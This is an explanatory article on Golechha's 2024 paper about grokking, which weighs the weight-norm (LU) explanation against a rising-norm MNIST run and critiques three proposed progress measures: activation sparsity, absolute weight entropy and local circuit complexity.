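# Golechha's "Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks" (2024)

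## Grokking and the weight-norm explanation

*Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks* (2024) is a paper by Satvik Golechha, an independent researcher, about grokking. In grokking, a neural network memorizes its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then learns to handle new ones too, although the data and training procedure have not changed. Golechha argues that the overall size of a network's weights does not cause grokking, disputing an influential paper that based its explanation on weight size. Golechha proposes tracking three other quantities instead: activation sparsity, absolute weight entropy and approximate local circuit complexity. The paper has five pages of main text and four appendices. Golechha posted it as a preprint on 21 May 2024, revised it on 20 June, and presented it as a poster at the High-dimensional Learning Dynamics workshop of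 ICML 2024, a large machine-learning conference.

### Memorizing first, generalizing later

A neural network uses a fixed procedure and a long list of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input (such as the pixels of a handwritten digit) into an output (a guess at which digit it is). Training changes the weights in many small steps, each meant to lower the training loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of labelled examples. Training accuracy is the share of those examples the network gets right, and test accuracy is the share it gets right on examples kept out of training. A network that does well on both has generalized, while one with near-perfect training accuracy but poor test accuracy has memorized, or overfitted.

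Training and test accuracy usually climb more or less together, and further training seldom helps much if test accuracy is still poor once the network has fitted its training set. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported an exception. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to fill in the table of division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. With half of the table as training data, the network's training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but its test accuracy hardly moved until about 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to catch up. The delay was longer with less data. On another table, with 25 to 30% of the entries available for training, removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%.

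The late jump looks sudden, but something inside the network may change steadily beforehand. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) used the term "progress measure" for a single number, computed from the network's weights during training, that predicts how long the network will take to succeed. In their experiments, such numbers changed gradually while loss and accuracy stayed flat. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) later built progress measures for grokking in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*.

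### Weight norm and weight decay

The weight norm (strictly, the L2 norm) is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the weights. If the weights are treated as the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional space, the norm is the point's distance from the origin, and the only other information in the weights is the point's direction from the origin.

Weight decay is a rule that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, write the update as

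new weights = (1 − λ) × old weights − α × gradient,

where the gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, α is the learning rate (the size of the training step) and λ is the rate of decay. Under plain gradient descent this amounts to adding a penalty on the squared norm to the loss. Under Adam, a popular optimizer that rescales the step for each weight by the past size of its gradients, the two come apart, because Adam rescales the penalty's gradient as well. Loshchilov and Hutter therefore proposed AdamW, which applies the decay separately, and most of the experiments below use it.

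Power and colleagues found an early hint that weight decay was related to grokking. When they tested ways to help their networks generalize, weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed compared with most alternatives. However, their division run used Adam without weight decay, a setting they chose to show how late generalization can begin.

### The LU mechanism

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) turned the hint into a theory and produced grokking on images, text and molecules. The paper appeared at ICLR 2023 as a "top 25% paper". A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still lists among the basic findings on grokking that controlling the weight norm at the start of training can induce or eliminate it.

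The theory rests on what Liu and colleagues call a reduced loss. For each weight norm w, they find the weights θ*(w) that minimize the training loss among all weight vectors θ of that norm. In practice, this means training as usual but rescaling the weights back to norm w after every step. The reduced version of any quantity f is its value at those weights, f̃(w) = f(θ*(w)). Computing this for the training and test losses at different values of w turns a loss surface over hundreds of thousands of weights into two curves that depend only on w.

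Plotted this way, training loss looks like an L. It is high at small norms, where the network cannot fit the data, then drops to nearly zero. In principle it stays there as the norm grows, because spare weights can add to the norm without changing what the network computes. Test loss looks like a U, with its lowest point around some norm w_c. Liu and colleagues call the range around w_c the Goldilocks zone. They took the term from Stanislav Fort and Adam Scherlis's *The Goldilocks zone* (2018), which used it for a range of distances from the origin where the loss surface is unusually convex, or bowl-shaped.

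If a network starts with a norm well above w_c, training quickly takes it to nearby weights that fit the training data. The network has memorized the data, but its norm is still large, where the L-shaped training loss curve is flat and the U-shaped test loss curve is high. The gradient of the training loss is now almost zero, so the main remaining effect is weight decay, which slowly shrinks the weights. Test accuracy improves when the norm reaches the Goldilocks zone. Strictly, Liu and colleagues attribute grokking to the mismatch between the two loss curves as the norm varies, not to the norm itself.

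The length of the delay follows in two lines. If decay is the only force acting, the norm shrinks at a rate proportional to itself, so that w(t) ≈ w₀ exp(−γt), where w₀ is the starting norm and γ the strength of weight decay. Setting w(t) equal to w_c and solving for t gives

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / γ.

Halving the weight decay γ doubles the wait before generalization, but doubling the starting norm has a much smaller effect, adding only ln 2/γ. A network that starts at or below w_c should generalize promptly because its norm doesn't have to shrink first. Liu and colleagues suggest that grokking is rare in practice because standard initializations give norms no larger than w_c.

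Later theory has kept the form of this formula. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) derive a delay proportional to the logarithm of a ratio of squared norms, divided by a contraction rate that depends on learning rate times weight decay. In 293 runs on modular arithmetic and a parity task, they found that the delay depended inversely on both learning rate and weight decay, as predicted. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) proves that, for vanishingly small decay λ, the weights first settle on a solution and then, from a time of about 1/λ, drift towards smaller norm. This theorem covers only training and does not imply that test loss falls during the drift, so evidence linking small norm to good generalization still has to come from experiment.

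### Evidence for the theory

The cleanest experiment in *Omnigrok* uses artificial data. One small network, the teacher, labels 100 random training inputs and 100 test inputs, and a second network of the same shape, the student, learns to reproduce the labels. Liu and colleagues multiplied the student's standard starting weights by a constant, the initialization scale. At a scale of 0.5, the student generalized quickly regardless of weight decay. At a scale of 2, it never generalized within the 100,000-step run without weight decay, grokked with a decay of 0.03, and generalized sooner with a decay of 1. In a finer sweep between 0.03 and 1, the time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to the decay, while the time to reach 95% training accuracy did not depend on it, as the formula requires.

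For real images they used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. To see grokking, they had to make two unusual changes, cutting the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarging the starting weights. The smaller training set matters because, in their landscape plots, more data widens the Goldilocks zone until the mismatch largely disappears. With both changes, a three-layer network fitted its training set quickly, and its test accuracy rose much later.

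The inverse rule holds less well on MNIST than for the student networks. At an initialization scale of 9, it fitted the runs only for weight decay between roughly 0.1 and 1. Below that range, the network generalized sooner than the rule predicts. The main MNIST runs used mean squared error. When Liu and colleagues switched to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the Goldilocks zone was broader and they had to raise the scale to about 100. Test accuracy climbed early to 30–40%, stayed there for a long time, and then rose to about 75%. They still count this as grokking, but concede that the curves are less clean.

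The effect was even weaker on IMDb, a set of film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. With 1,000 reviews, a scale of 6 and a weight decay of 1, the network overfitted within 100 steps and began to generalize at around 1,000. Liu and colleagues call this signal weak, and generalization improved less sharply than on MNIST or in arithmetic.

Grokking on arithmetic is hard for the theory to explain because it occurs with ordinary starting weights. Liu and colleagues answer that w_c depends on how the network represents its inputs. Once a network has found a good representation of the numbers, the remaining task is much easier and can be done with smaller weights, so a norm that suited the bad representation is now too large. They tested the norm's role by controlling it in a transformer learning addition modulo 113. The norm normally rises during memorization and drops below its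 starting value as the network generalizes. When they reduced the starting weights to 0.8 of the usual scale and held the norm there throughout training, training and test accuracy rose together and the delay almost vanished.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the experimenters set the norm and the delay changed as a result. It leaves open whether the network has to pass through a particular norm, and newer work suggests that it does not. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, held the norm of networks learning modular addition at several levels around the value at which they grok when the norm is not fixed. The networks grokked at every level tested in that range, but the time they needed grew exponentially with the norm. This supports the theory's claim that the norm controls the delay on such tasks, but counts against its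 claim that the weights must enter a fixed zone before the network can generalize.

### What the formula implies for Golechha's network

Golechha reuses the MNIST design with 1,000 training images, a learning rate of 0.001, weight decay of 0.01, an initialization scale of 8 and 100,000 training steps. The following calculation, which appears in neither paper, estimates how far weight decay could move such a network's weights. It assumes a network with 784 inputs (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 200 units and 10 outputs, built with the defaults of PyTorch, a common software library.

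According to PyTorch's documentation, a *Linear* layer with n inputs draws its starting weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n. The average square of such a weight is 1/(3n). A layer with m outputs has n × m weights, so their squares add up to about m/3. The three layers contribute 66.7, 66.7 and 3.3, and the biases (constants added to each unit) bring the total to about 137. The square root of that total is 11.7, and multiplying by 8 gives a starting norm of about 94.

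PyTorch's *AdamW* multiplies the weight decay by the learning rate, unlike Loshchilov and Hutter's formula, so each step removes a fraction 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 of every weight. Over 100,000 steps, this shrinks the weights by a factor of e, about 2.72, and takes the norm from 94 to about 34. The norm axis in Golechha's plot of the run has marks at 40, 60 and 80, which fits a fall over roughly this range.

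So decay alone would leave the network at nearly three times the standard norm when training ends. It would need ln 8 × 100,000 steps, or about 208,000, to undo the factor of 8 completely, and the run is only half that long. The network still groks within the run, so either the Goldilocks zone for this task reaches well above the standard norm, or something besides weight decay helps. The second possibility would fit what Liu and colleagues saw on MNIST at low decay, and 0.01 is well below the range in which their inverse rule held.

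Enlarging the initial weights also enlarges the network's initial outputs. The hidden units are ReLUs, which pass positive values on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so multiplying the weights of all three layers by 8 multiplies the initial outputs by about 8³ = 512, ignoring the biases. The MNIST runs alone therefore don't show whether the large weights or the large outputs delay generalization. In a related result, Truong, Doan and colleagues found that their delay law changed in networks with layer normalization, which separates the size of the weights from the scale of what the network computes.

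### Training without weight decay

At γ = 0 the formula gives an infinite delay. Once a network has memorized at a large norm, neither the data nor weight decay moves its weights, so it should never generalize, which is what happened to the student networks at scale 2. Liu and colleagues allow an exception for implicit regularization, an optimizer's tendency to favour some solutions over others even when no term in the loss rewards them. They suggest this may move the weights towards the Goldilocks zone without weight decay. On QM9, a database of small molecules, they trained a network with weight decay set to zero and starting weights at three times the usual scale, and its test loss still dropped sharply after about 10,000 steps. They concluded that some implicit regularization must be at work, but did not identify it.

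The exception makes the theory hard to refute by switching off weight decay, because any late generalization can then be taken as a sign of implicit regularization. But the theory still requires the norm to fall if a network starts above the zone. Runs in which the norm rises are therefore harder for the theory to explain than runs that merely lack decay, and several have been reported. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular addition and subtraction without weight decay while the norm rose continuously. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) repeated the MNIST experiment with zero decay and saw test accuracy climb after about 100,000 steps, again with a growing norm. Golechha (2024) deliberately raised the norm by adding a reward for large weights to the loss while keeping weight decay on, and the network generalized as the norm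 rose.

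## The experiment in which the weight norm rises

Golechha argues against the weight-norm explanation by comparing two training runs that differ in one term of the loss. The default run is the repeat of Liu and colleagues' MNIST experiment described above, with starting weights eight times the usual size and a weight decay of 0.01. Golechha measures test accuracy on 1,000 held-out images. In this run, the weight norm falls and the network groks, as the theory predicts.

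The rising-norm run replaces the ordinary loss L with

L′ = L − δ Σ w²,

where the sum runs over all the weights and δ is a small positive constant. Training lowers L′, and one way to lower it is to make the weights larger. Golechha searched by hand for a value of δ at which the network would grok while its norm kept growing, and settled on 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The accuracy curves look like ordinary grokking, with the network fitting its training images early and test accuracy rising much later. Meanwhile, the weight norm climbs from roughly 100 towards 400. By the estimate above, a network with standard starting weights has a norm of about 11.7, so this network's final norm is more than 30 times as large.

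### Errors and gaps in the reporting

In the paper's first version, titled *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Datasets* (2024), Golechha printed the extra term with a plus sign, which would penalize large weights and make the norm fall faster. Since the plotted norm rises, the mistake is probably in the formula, not the code. Golechha corrected the sign in the second version and softened the main claim from disproving Liu and colleagues' hypothesis to contradicting it.

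The loss function is also uncertain. Golechha refers to cross-entropy throughout the text but lists mean squared error in the table of settings. Mean squared error seems more likely, because Liu and colleagues had to raise the initialization scale to about 100 to see grokking with cross-entropy, and Golechha's scale is 8. The choice of loss affects how surprising the result is. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, scaling up its outputs lowers cross-entropy further, so training favours larger weights even without a reward for them. Mean squared error doesn't favour larger weights in this way, because its targets are fixed.

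Golechha shows one curve per setting and reports no repeats with other random seeds, though timing can vary a great deal between seeds. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 97 with five seeds. In four of them, the delay between memorizing and generalizing ranged from 20,000 to 210,000 steps, and the fifth did not generalize within 400,000. One run is enough to show that a network can grok while its norm rises, but not to show how often this happens or whether the reward for large weights lengthened the delay.

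The paper's title refers to real-world tasks in the plural, but the counterexample comes only from MNIST. Golechha also trained a network on IMDb film reviews, using Liu and colleagues' settings, but that network's weight norm fell.

### Why such a small reward works

At the start of training, the squared weights add up to about 8,800, so the reward changes the loss by less than 0.000002. Under plain gradient descent the reward would have no visible effect, because each step would enlarge a weight by a fraction 2 × 0.001 × δ, or 4 × 10⁻¹³, which comes to 0.000004% over the whole run.

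The explanation probably lies in how Adam scales its steps. The calculation that follows is not in Golechha's paper. It assumes that Golechha kept Adam's default settings, which the paper does not state. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and changes the weight by

−α × m / (√v + ε),

where α is the learning rate, here 0.001, and ε is a constant of 10⁻⁸ that prevents division by zero. The reward contributes a gradient of −2δw, or −4 × 10⁻¹⁰ × w. Call the gradient of the ordinary loss the data gradient. If it is far below ε, then √v is negligible too, and the weight grows at each step by

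0.001 × (4 × 10⁻¹⁰ / 10⁻⁸) × w = 0.00004 × w.

Dividing by ε multiplies the reward by 100 million. Weight decay removes 0.00001 × w at each step, so the weight grows by a net 0.00003 × w. The reward and weight decay would cancel at δ = 5 × 10⁻¹¹, a quarter of the value Golechha chose.

This holds only for weights with a very small data gradient. If a weight's data gradient has typical size g, the reward outweighs the decay only when 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ / (g + 10⁻⁸) is greater than 0.01, which means g must be below 3 × 10⁻⁸. Golechha used all 1,000 training images at every step, which helps because gradients can then become tiny once the network has fitted the data. Liu and colleagues used batches of 200, which leave some noise in the gradient until every image is fitted.

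The calculation also suggests that the growth was uneven. If every weight had grown at the full rate from the first step, the norm would have risen about sixteenfold, to around 1,500. (The factor would be e³, or about 20, but growth slows once the weights are large enough for the reward's own gradient to matter in √v.) The plotted norm reaches only about 400, so many weights must have grown later, more slowly or not at all. Growth at a constant percentage rate also adds most to the norm late in a run. A weight that grows by 0.003% per step is only 35% larger after 10,000 steps. The norm when test accuracy climbs is therefore more informative than the final 400, but Golechha doesn't give it as a number.

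Golechha describes the optimizer as AdamW with a weight decay of 0.01 and never mentions switching the decay off. For weights with no data gradient, the reward outweighs the decay, and the net effect is that of a weight decay of −0.03, but ordinary decay still outweighs the reward for weights with larger data gradients. Later authors have sometimes misdescribed the run, as when Truong and colleagues write in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* that Golechha saw grokking "even without weight decay".

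Grokking without weight decay had been reported before Golechha's paper, both in Liu and colleagues' run on molecules and in a 2023 paper by Kumar, Bordelon, Gershman and Pehlevan, which Golechha doesn't cite. According to *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025), Kumar and colleagues showed that grokking can occur without weight decay when a network moves late from "lazy" to "rich" training. In the lazy phase, the network fits the data using roughly the features it started with, and in the rich phase it learns new ones. This explanation of delayed generalization doesn't require the norm to fall.

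### What the run refutes

Under the LU mechanism, if a network starts above the Goldilocks zone, its weight norm must fall before it can generalize. Golechha's network started with a large norm, which then rose, and the network generalized anyway. Golechha concludes that a falling norm can't be what made it generalize.

If the zone on this task were wide enough to include norms of 100 or more, the network would have started inside it, and by the same theory it should have generalized promptly. A single counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what must happen, so it doesn't matter that Golechha searched for a suitable δ.

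If the measured norm is the right one, the run shows that a falling norm is not necessary for grokking. Golechha also concludes that weight norms "are not causative", but this doesn't follow, because a cause need not be necessary for its effect. Matches cause fires, for example, even though fires can start without them. Testing whether the norm has any effect would require changing it while keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the delay changes. Golechha's reward would be convenient for this, because runs with several values of δ and the same starting weights would show whether faster growth means later generalization, but Golechha reports only one value.

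When Liu and colleagues held a transformer's weight norm at a low level on modular addition, the delay almost vanished, which is evidence that the norm affects the delay. Another network grokking at a high norm doesn't cancel that result, but it does show that the norm is an incomplete explanation, at least for MNIST.

### Weights that do nothing

Another objection follows from the calculation above, and nobody appears to have tested it. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, so some pixels near the edge are likely to be blank in all 1,000 training images. If a blank pixel enters the network as zero, its weights are always multiplied by zero, so they don't affect the training loss and get no gradient from the data. The reward can therefore enlarge them freely from the first step.

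About 100 such pixels, out of 784, could account for the whole rise even if no other weight grew. Each pixel has 200 weights, whose squares add up to about 5.4 at the start. If those weights grew at the full rate for 100,000 steps, their squares would add up to about 1,500. A norm of 400 corresponds to a sum of squares of 160,000, which is about 100 times as much. The weights that the network does use could meanwhile be shrinking under ordinary decay, as the LU mechanism describes, even as the total norm rose.

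Whether this happened depends on details that Golechha does not report, such as how many pixels were blank in every training image and how the inputs were scaled. A common way of preparing MNIST subtracts the average brightness, which turns blank pixels into a non-zero constant and gives their weights a data gradient. There is also some reason to doubt the objection, because if a few test images had ink where every training image was blank, the greatly enlarged weights would distort the network's answers on them and might lower test accuracy. Golechha could settle the matter by plotting the norm separately for each layer, or by removing the blank pixels and repeating the run.

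Liu and colleagues' own reasoning supports the objection. They attribute the flat part of the training loss curve to spare weights, which must also leave test loss unchanged. Adding such weights to a network that generalizes well at a small norm can produce one that generalizes equally well at a large norm. The U-shaped test curve therefore describes the solutions that training usually finds at each norm, not all the solutions that exist there.

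However, this defence requires the theory to specify which weights count, and Liu and colleagues state the theory in terms of the total norm. Truong and colleagues met the same problem in a small attention model with layer normalization. When they changed the amount of training data, the total norm at the moment of grokking varied by 15–17%, while the norm of the final output matrix, which sets the scale of the model's answers, varied by only 3–5%. The total was the wrong quantity to measure because most of the weights could change size with little effect on the output.

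The objection does not defend the theory against every case of a rising norm. The MNIST run by Prakash and Martin described earlier used no weight decay. If it also did not reward large weights, a weight with no data gradient would not have changed, so the growth must have come from weights that affect the training loss.

### Other penalties, other norms

If weight decay helps only because small weights happen to suit the task, penalizing a different property should also produce grokking on tasks which that property suits. Notsawo and colleagues tested this with two other penalties. The L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights and drives many of them to zero. The nuclear norm adds up the singular values of each weight matrix and favours low-rank matrices, which are built from a few simple patterns. Networks trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 97 grokked under either penalty,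 and the delay was longer when the penalty was weaker. Under the L1 penalty, the L2 norm of the weights increased even as the network generalized.

They also prove that, under certain conditions on the loss, a network that has fit its training data needs a further time proportional to 1/(αβ) to reduce the penalty, where α is the learning rate and β the strength of the penalty. If networks with a low penalty generalize well, this is also the delay before grokking. Liu and colleagues' finding that the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay then looks like one case of a more general rule, so it is weaker evidence for the special role of the L2 norm than it first appears.

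In another experiment by Notsawo and colleagues, the norm falls without real generalization. The task is to recover a list of 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 measurements. With a small L1 penalty, gradient descent first fits the measurements and much later finds the true list. With an L2 penalty and large starting values, the error on the true list drops abruptly as the norm falls but never gets close to zero. They call this "grokking without understanding". The list with the smallest L2 norm that fits the measurements spreads its values over many entries, so shrinking the norm leads to the wrong answer.

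These results support Golechha's general point more firmly than the MNIST run does, because they include a proof and an explanation. They don't confirm the MNIST result itself, though. Notsawo and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images and found that penalty strength had the same effect on the delay, but they report only the network's accuracy, not its weight norm.

### Does the norm set the delay?

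Some newer evidence supports a role for the norm in grokking. Manir and Rupa measured the size of the weights when five networks of the same width grokked, again on addition modulo 97. They used the root mean square, which is the norm divided by the square root of the number of weights. It averaged 0.0219, with a standard deviation of 0.0032, although the delays ranged from 12,000 to 180,000 steps. A network with ReLU units took 6.9 times as long as one with GELU units, a smoother alternative, but both grokked at almost the same value. Manir and Rupa conclude that there is a threshold, and that the choice of unit affects only how fast a network reaches it.

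The evidence for a threshold is thin. Each network was trained with only one seed, and the values range from 0.0160 to 0.0254. More importantly, weight decay was shrinking the weights in every run, and the networks grokked as the norm was levelling off. Networks that generalize at quite different times will therefore have similar norms when they generalize, whether or not the norm causes it.

Truong and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the norm themselves, in the experiment described earlier. They compared networks trained on addition modulo 59 with the same starting weights and the same data. After memorization, they held each network's norm at a chosen multiple of its usual value at grokking. With 16 seeds per setting, the median time to grok was 1,492 steps at 0.85 times the usual norm, 4,077 at the usual norm, 13,426 at 1.15 times and 27,925 at 1.3 times. None of the networks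 held at 1.3 times the usual norm grokked before step 20,000, so an experiment that stopped there would have suggested that a high norm prevents grokking altogether.

The rescaling itself was not responsible, since networks held at their usual norm grokked at about the usual time. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights only once and then let training continue normally, the delay hardly changed, because the norm soon drifted back.

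This is much better evidence about causes than a rising norm in one run or similar norms across several runs. On modular addition, the norm strongly affects when a network generalizes, which contradicts Golechha's broader conclusion. But the networks didn't need to reach any particular norm within the tested range, which agrees with Golechha's narrower conclusion. Manir and Rupa's apparent threshold may just be the norm that weight decay has produced by the time the network is ready to generalize.

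The implications for MNIST are less clear. Under Truong and colleagues' exponential law, doubling the norm would multiply the delay by about 1,800, but the delay was already growing more slowly than exponentially at 1.3 times the usual norm, and they leave open whether grokking stops at some much higher norm. Golechha's network finishes at about four times its starting norm, far outside the range they studied. On sparse parity, where the network must find the few input bits that determine the answer, holding the norm high had no effect beyond that of using less weight decay. Truong and colleagues ran no tests on images, and neither paper tested the question directly on Golechha's task by holding an MNIST network at several norms and timing its generalization.

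## The three proposed measures

Golechha proposes three quantities in place of the weight norm. They can be computed from only the weights and the training images, so they could in principle reveal generalization without held-out data. Golechha claims that they have a "stronger correlation" with grokking than the weight norm, but gives no correlation coefficients. The evidence is curves from single runs, mainly the default run and the rising-norm run.

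### Activation sparsity

A unit's activation is its output for a given input. Golechha defines the sparsity of a layer as

S = (1/D) Σᵢ (1/n) Σⱼ 1[aᵢⱼ < τ],

where aᵢⱼ is the activation of unit j on training image i, D is the number of images, n is the number of units and τ is a threshold. The bracket counts as 1 if the activation is below the threshold and 0 otherwise. A sparsity of 0.8 means that, on an average image, 80% of the units are switched off or nearly so.

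Golechha doesn't specify the threshold τ or the layer. The threshold can't be zero, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number and S would always be 0. If τ were well above zero, the measure would depend on the size of the weights, since shrinking them all pushes more activations below τ even if each unit still responds to the same inputs.

Golechha bases the link between sparsity and generalization on earlier work with mixed findings. One cited paper found sparse layers in networks that generalize well, while another found that sparsity rises just before test loss gets worse. In both of Golechha's own runs, sparsity levels off just before test accuracy starts to climb. A plateau is hard to use as a warning because sparsity can also be flat when test accuracy isn't about to rise.

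In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) trained an image transformer on random labels, so there was nothing to generalize. After training, fewer than 10% of the units in every layer were active. Sparsity can therefore develop in a network that has only memorized, which weakens the link between sparsity and generalization.

Later work on grokking does not find the same plateau. Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, trained a small network on addition modulo 53 and saw the share of inactive units drop quickly during memorization, then rise with further training. Both the low point and generalization came sooner with stronger weight decay. *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025), which uses data from a physical model of magnets, attributes the rise in sparsity to weight decay combined with large starting weights. With default starting weights and no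 decay, sparsity stayed constant and the network did not grok. Sparsity may therefore be another effect of the training settings that produce grokking.

### Absolute weight entropy

For a layer with weight matrix W, Golechha defines

H(W) = −Σ |w| log |w|,

where the sum runs over all the weights in the layer and the logarithm is natural. The formula comes from Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a probability distribution is spread. Golechha acknowledges that weights are not probabilities, but treats |w| as a rough measure of how strongly one unit affects a unit in the next layer.

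Golechha expects training to enlarge a few important weights and shrink the many unimportant ones. This would concentrate the layer's influence in fewer weights and lower the entropy, which Golechha takes as a sign of robust generalization. The figures seem consistent with this, since in both runs the entropy hardly changes while the network overfits, then falls sharply as it generalizes.

However, the formula responds to the overall size of the weights as well as to how they are distributed. Let N be the sum of the absolute weights, and let p = |w|/N be each weight's share of it. The shares add up to 1, so they have a true Shannon entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p. Substituting |w| = Np into Golechha's formula gives

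H(W) = N (H(p) − log N).

Doubling every weight leaves H(p) unchanged but doubles N, so it changes H(W).

The following estimate, which is not in Golechha's paper, shows how large this effect is. It uses the middle layer, which has 200 × 200 weights, and the PyTorch defaults described earlier. Multiplied by 8, the starting weights are uniform between −a and a, with a = 8/√200 = 0.566. For mn weights of this kind, Golechha derives the closed form

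H = mn (a/4 − (a/2) log a),

which gives about 12,100. The entropy axes in Golechha's plots go up to 12,000, and the same formula gives about 39,000 for the first layer and 600 for the last, so the plots very probably show the middle layer.

The closed form has its maximum at a = 1/√e, or 0.607, and the network starts almost exactly there. Any marked change in scale, in either direction, therefore lowers the measure:

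| Change to the middle layer | a | Golechha's entropy | True entropy H(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting weights) | 0.566 | 12,100 | 10.4 |
| Every weight shrinks by a factor of e | 0.208 | 8,600 | 10.4 |
| Every weight grows by 77% | 1 | 10,000 | 10.4 |

Weight decay alone would shrink the weights by a factor of e over the 100,000 steps of the default run. The timing would also look right. Decay alone would lower the entropy only from 12,100 to about 12,000 in the first 10,000 steps, then to 8,600 over the remaining 90,000. Golechha plots training steps on a logarithmic axis, where the first 10,000 steps take up four fifths of the width, so decay alone would produce a long flat stretch and then a sharp drop, whether or not the network generalized.

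The fall in both runs is weaker evidence for the measure than it appears. Although the weight norm moves in opposite directions, shrinking weights would lower the measure in one run and growing weights would lower it in the other. The plots can't show whether the weights also became more concentrated, as Golechha's explanation requires. Plotting H(p) would settle this, because it changes only if the shares change. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) uses a related measure, dividing a weight matrix's squared singular values by their sum before computing their entropy.

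Golechha also mistakenly reasons that important weights add more to H(W) as they grow. A weight's contribution, −|w| log |w|, increases only until |w| reaches 1/e, or about 0.37. It then shrinks, and becomes negative when |w| exceeds 1. About 35% of the middle layer's starting weights already exceed 0.37 in magnitude.

In the rising-norm run, the total norm roughly quadrupled. If every weight in the middle layer had quadrupled, the entropy measure would have dropped to about −14,000, but the marks on the plot's axis run from 8,000 to 12,000. Most of the growth must therefore have been in other layers or in a small share of this layer's weights, which fits the suspicion that the reward mainly enlarged weights attached to blank pixels.

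### Approximate local circuit complexity

This measure tests how much a network's answers change when some of its weights are missing. The network outputs one number, called a logit, for each digit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Golechha sets a random 10% of the weights to zero and compares the probabilities before (P) and after (P′) using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they move apart:

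Σᵢ Σ_y P(y|xᵢ) log [P(y|xᵢ) / P′(y|xᵢ)],

where i runs over the training images and y over the ten digits. Golechha takes a low value to mean that the network has learned "stable and reliable internal representations", and hence that it generalizes. The measure is also much cheaper to compute than earlier measures of a network's complexity.

The description leaves several details unclear. Golechha refers to zeroing 10% of the model's weights in one place and 10% of one layer's weights in another, without saying which layer. Golechha also does not say how many random selections of weights went into each plotted value, and a single selection could give a noisy result. The formula sums the divergence over all 1,000 images, but the plotted range of 0 to 15 looks more like an average per image.

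Like the entropy, the KL divergence depends on the scale of the logits. If a network has two classes whose logits differ by 1, and removing some weights halves the difference to 0.5, the divergence is 0.026. With logits ten times as large, the difference falls from 10 to 5 and the divergence is only 0.006. With logits a tenth as large, the divergence is 0.0003. The network gives the same answer in every case, and the removal does the same relative damage. If the removal instead reverses the answer, changing the difference from 1 to −1, the divergence is 0.46, and with logits ten times as large it is 10. So the measure may change because the size of the logits changed, even if robustness did not.

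The choice of loss affects how serious this is. In *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, Truong (2026) held the weight norm of networks learning modular addition fixed and divided their logits by a constant. Under cross-entropy, this changed the logits' size considerably, and restoring them to their usual size removed 83–89% of the extra delay that a 15% higher norm had caused. Under mean squared error, their size barely changed, because the training targets fix it. If Golechha used mean squared error, as seems likely, the logits on training images should stay near 0 and 1 once the network has fitted them.

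Scale can still affect the curves in two ways. The network's initial outputs are about 512 times the usual size, so the measure should change a lot during memorization as the outputs shrink toward the targets. After that, weight decay shrinks the weights, and removing small weights changes the output less than removing large ones. In the default run, this effect alone could lower the measure.

A version based on accuracy avoids the problem with logits, because accuracy depends only on which logit is largest. Salah and Yevick tested their networks with dropout, which switches off a random share of units, at rates from 0 to 0.9. After 1,000 passes through the training data, when test accuracy had begun to rise, even a little dropout lowered it. After about 1,500 passes, when the network had generalized, rates below 0.2 had almost no effect. This supports Golechha's idea that networks become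 more robust as they generalize, although, unlike Golechha's measure, their test needs held-out data.

The network's internal representations probably do not become steadily more reliable on Golechha's task. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) studied the MNIST setup that Golechha borrowed from Liu and colleagues. At different points in training, they fitted a new final layer to the hidden units' outputs to test how well those outputs distinguished the digits. The new layer's accuracy fell before grokking, so the hidden representations were getting worse while the network's own final layer overfitted. Both problems and the delay disappeared when they used ordinary starting weights and the full training set. Chou and colleagues conclude that grokking in this setup is an artifact of the training recipe. If they are right, a measure that tracks grokking closely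 here may not be informative about networks trained in the usual way.

### The dropout and IMDb runs

Golechha also trained the MNIST network with a dropout rate of 0.3 in each linear layer. Training and test accuracy then rose together, without the delay. Golechha considers this consistent with the circuit complexity measure, since dropout trains a network to cope with missing parts. But dropout is a common method for reducing overfitting and could have removed the delay in other ways. A better test would compare several dropout rates and check whether the delay shrinks in step with the measure.

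The dropout run may be more informative about the weight norm, a point Golechha does not make. Its norm axis is marked from 80 to 100, compared with 40 to 80 in the default run. The network thus seems to have generalized promptly at a norm that, according to the LU mechanism, should have had to fall first. Liu and colleagues could reply that dropout changes which solutions training finds at each norm, and so moves the Goldilocks zone.

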